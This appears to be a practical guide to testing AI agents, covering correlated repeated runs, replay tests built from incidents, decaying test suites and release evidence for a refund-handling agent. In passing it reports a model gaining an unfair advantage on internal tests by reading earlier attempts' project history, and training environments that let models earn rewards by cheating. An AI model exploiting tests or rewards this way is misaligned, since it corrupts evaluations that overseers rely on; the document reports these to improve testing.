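Repeated runs of a single ticket can make one agent look more reliable than another that makes just as many mistakes. For example, two agents might each succeed on 90% of runs overall. The first has a 90% chance of success on every ticket, while the second always succeeds on nine tickets in ten and always fails on the tenth. Eight runs of one randomly chosen ticket will all succeed 43% of the time for the first agent and 90% of the time for the second.

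Related tests cause the same problem. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, scored a model on sets of 100 maths problems. Scores typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between sets when each problem came from a different template, and by 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is a standard estimate of how much information is lost, where m is the number of runs in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. If the shop runs 43 tickets ten times each and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 430 runs are worth about 78 independent ones.

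The correlation, ρ, varies widely. Qiu estimated it at 0.74 for maths templates but only 0.037 for coding tasks from the same project. Qiu also found that results from earlier tests can predict ρ fairly well, so the shop can estimate it from its previous release's test results.

In one of Miller's examples, answering each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and four times cuts it by half, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. A shop planning 430 runs should usually choose 430 different tickets, then repeat the failed ones to see which failures are consistent and which are due to chance.

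Runs can also affect one another through the test environment. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tests by reading the project history left by earlier attempts. Several runs can fail together because the machine is short of memory. Each run should start from a clean copy of the environment, as Li and colleagues' runs do.

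### Turning an incident into a permanent test

Real failures make useful test cases because developers know they can happen. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, describe a way to build such tests from a recorded run. In one of their six examples, an agent uses the order number as the refund amount, so order 42 gets a $42 refund.

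The recording contains each model reply, tool call and result. The test replays the model's faulty request but runs the current refund tool, to check whether the tool now rejects the request. If the test also replayed the tool's old result, the repaired code would never run. In all six examples, tests that also replayed the old result failed both the faulty and the repaired version.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 deliberate small changes to the repaired tools. Tests that ran the tool detected 51 of them, and tests that replayed everything detected none. Of the 141 undetected changes, 110 made no difference to the recorded case, and the other 31 altered details such as a status label but still blocked the action. The models in these experiments were scripted, and the researchers wrote the incidents and tests together, so the results show how the method works but don't predict how many real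 faults it would catch.

For a wrong refund, the shop could follow these steps:

1. Save the trace and remove names, addresses and keys.
2. Write down the property that the run broke, or add one if every existing property passed.
3. Build the test and confirm that it fails on the release that caused the incident.
4. Repair the fault and confirm that the test passes.
5. Add nearby cases, such as a refund exactly at the limit and one just above it.
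6. If the model chose the wrong item, also run the real model on the ticket many times.

Step 3 is easy to skip, but it matters because a test that has never failed may be unable to fail. Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI*, part of a course for developers, assigns each test to the team that owned the incident. AWS's *AGENTOPS01-BP03 Develop test scenarios that accurately capture failures of dependent components* recommends testing against known failures after every change in behaviour, blocking releases that fail, and reviewing the collection every quarter.

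### How a test suite decays

Recordings become outdated as the harness and services change. Chawla and Koul's software raises an error if the agent calls a replayed part more or fewer times than it did in the recording, but it doesn't detect a change in the order of the calls. Each recording should therefore be labeled with a date and the release that produced it, and the shop should replace it when a contract test shows that the service's replies have changed.

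Tuning to the test tickets is harder to notice. If programmers keep rewriting the prompt until the same 50 tickets pass, the score rises even if the agent gets no better at other tickets. The shop should keep a second set that nobody uses while making changes, and refresh it with recent tickets. This set should not be made of reworded copies of the first. When Qiu first split questions into two groups by difficulty, most of the original questions in one group also appeared in the other in an easier or harder form. To avoid this overlap, the shop should keep all versions of a complaint in the same set.

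Ignored test failures do the most damage, because people learn to dismiss the warning. If a test fails 30% of the time and programmers rerun it until it passes, up to three runs in total, they will get a pass 97% of the time, and the fault will almost certainly reach customers. Programmers should fix the number of runs in advance and count every result.

Sometimes the test is wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce scientific results. One grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic's staff fixed faults like this and gave the model a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. Someone should therefore read the trace before blaming the agent, and anyone who sets a failing test aside should record a reason, an owner and a date for fixing it.

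Anthropic had a similar problem on a much larger scale with its training environments, the practice tasks it uses to train its models and score their work. By spring 2026 its teams were producing these tasks faster than its review system could check them. In April it stopped all changes to the environments used for its production models for about a month. Staff agreed on a common specification, rebuilt the review process and asked each environment's owner to test and repair it. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as broken tasks and ways for a model to earn rewards by cheating. Every repaired environment had to be recertified before returning to training.

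The controls still missed some faults. Reviewers wrongly dismissed some automated warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer, and Anthropic is now tightening the rules for dismissing warnings. Anthropic suspects that the work prevented more serious misbehaviour and that the remaining flaws may have contributed to the break-ins it disclosed in July, but it has no comparison to show how much difference the freeze made. The procedure still makes sense for a team whose tests have fallen behind its changes. The shop could stop new releases for a week, check every saved ticket and recording, and return repaired ones to use only after someone other than their author has approved them.

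### Evidence to demand before release

The person who approves a release should ask for:

- the release file, with the exact version of every part, and a list of differences from the last release;
- a separate list of the parts that the shop can't pin, with the latest result of each check on them;
- every wider permission, its worst single call and the name of its reviewer;
- the results of the exact, contract, fault and boundary tests that the change requires, all from this release;
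- the number of different tickets tested, the runs of each, and the thresholds set beforehand;
- the difference from the old version with its confidence interval, and the tickets that got worse;
- the number of serious violations and the upper bound on their rate, converted into cases a day;
- the disagreements found in the trial without side effects, with a decision on each;
- every failing test that somebody has set aside, with its reason and owner;
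- the limits on the live trial, the events that will stop it, and the time the last rollback rehearsal took.

A spelling correction in the harness's log messages needs only the first few of these, while a new model needs them all. If the release file doesn't match the agent that produced the test results, the reviewer should send the release back, because the results may not apply to the agent being released. In an emergency, staff should be able to lower a refund limit, remove a permission or stop the agent without waiting for this evidence, but a change that gives the agent more power should always wait for it.
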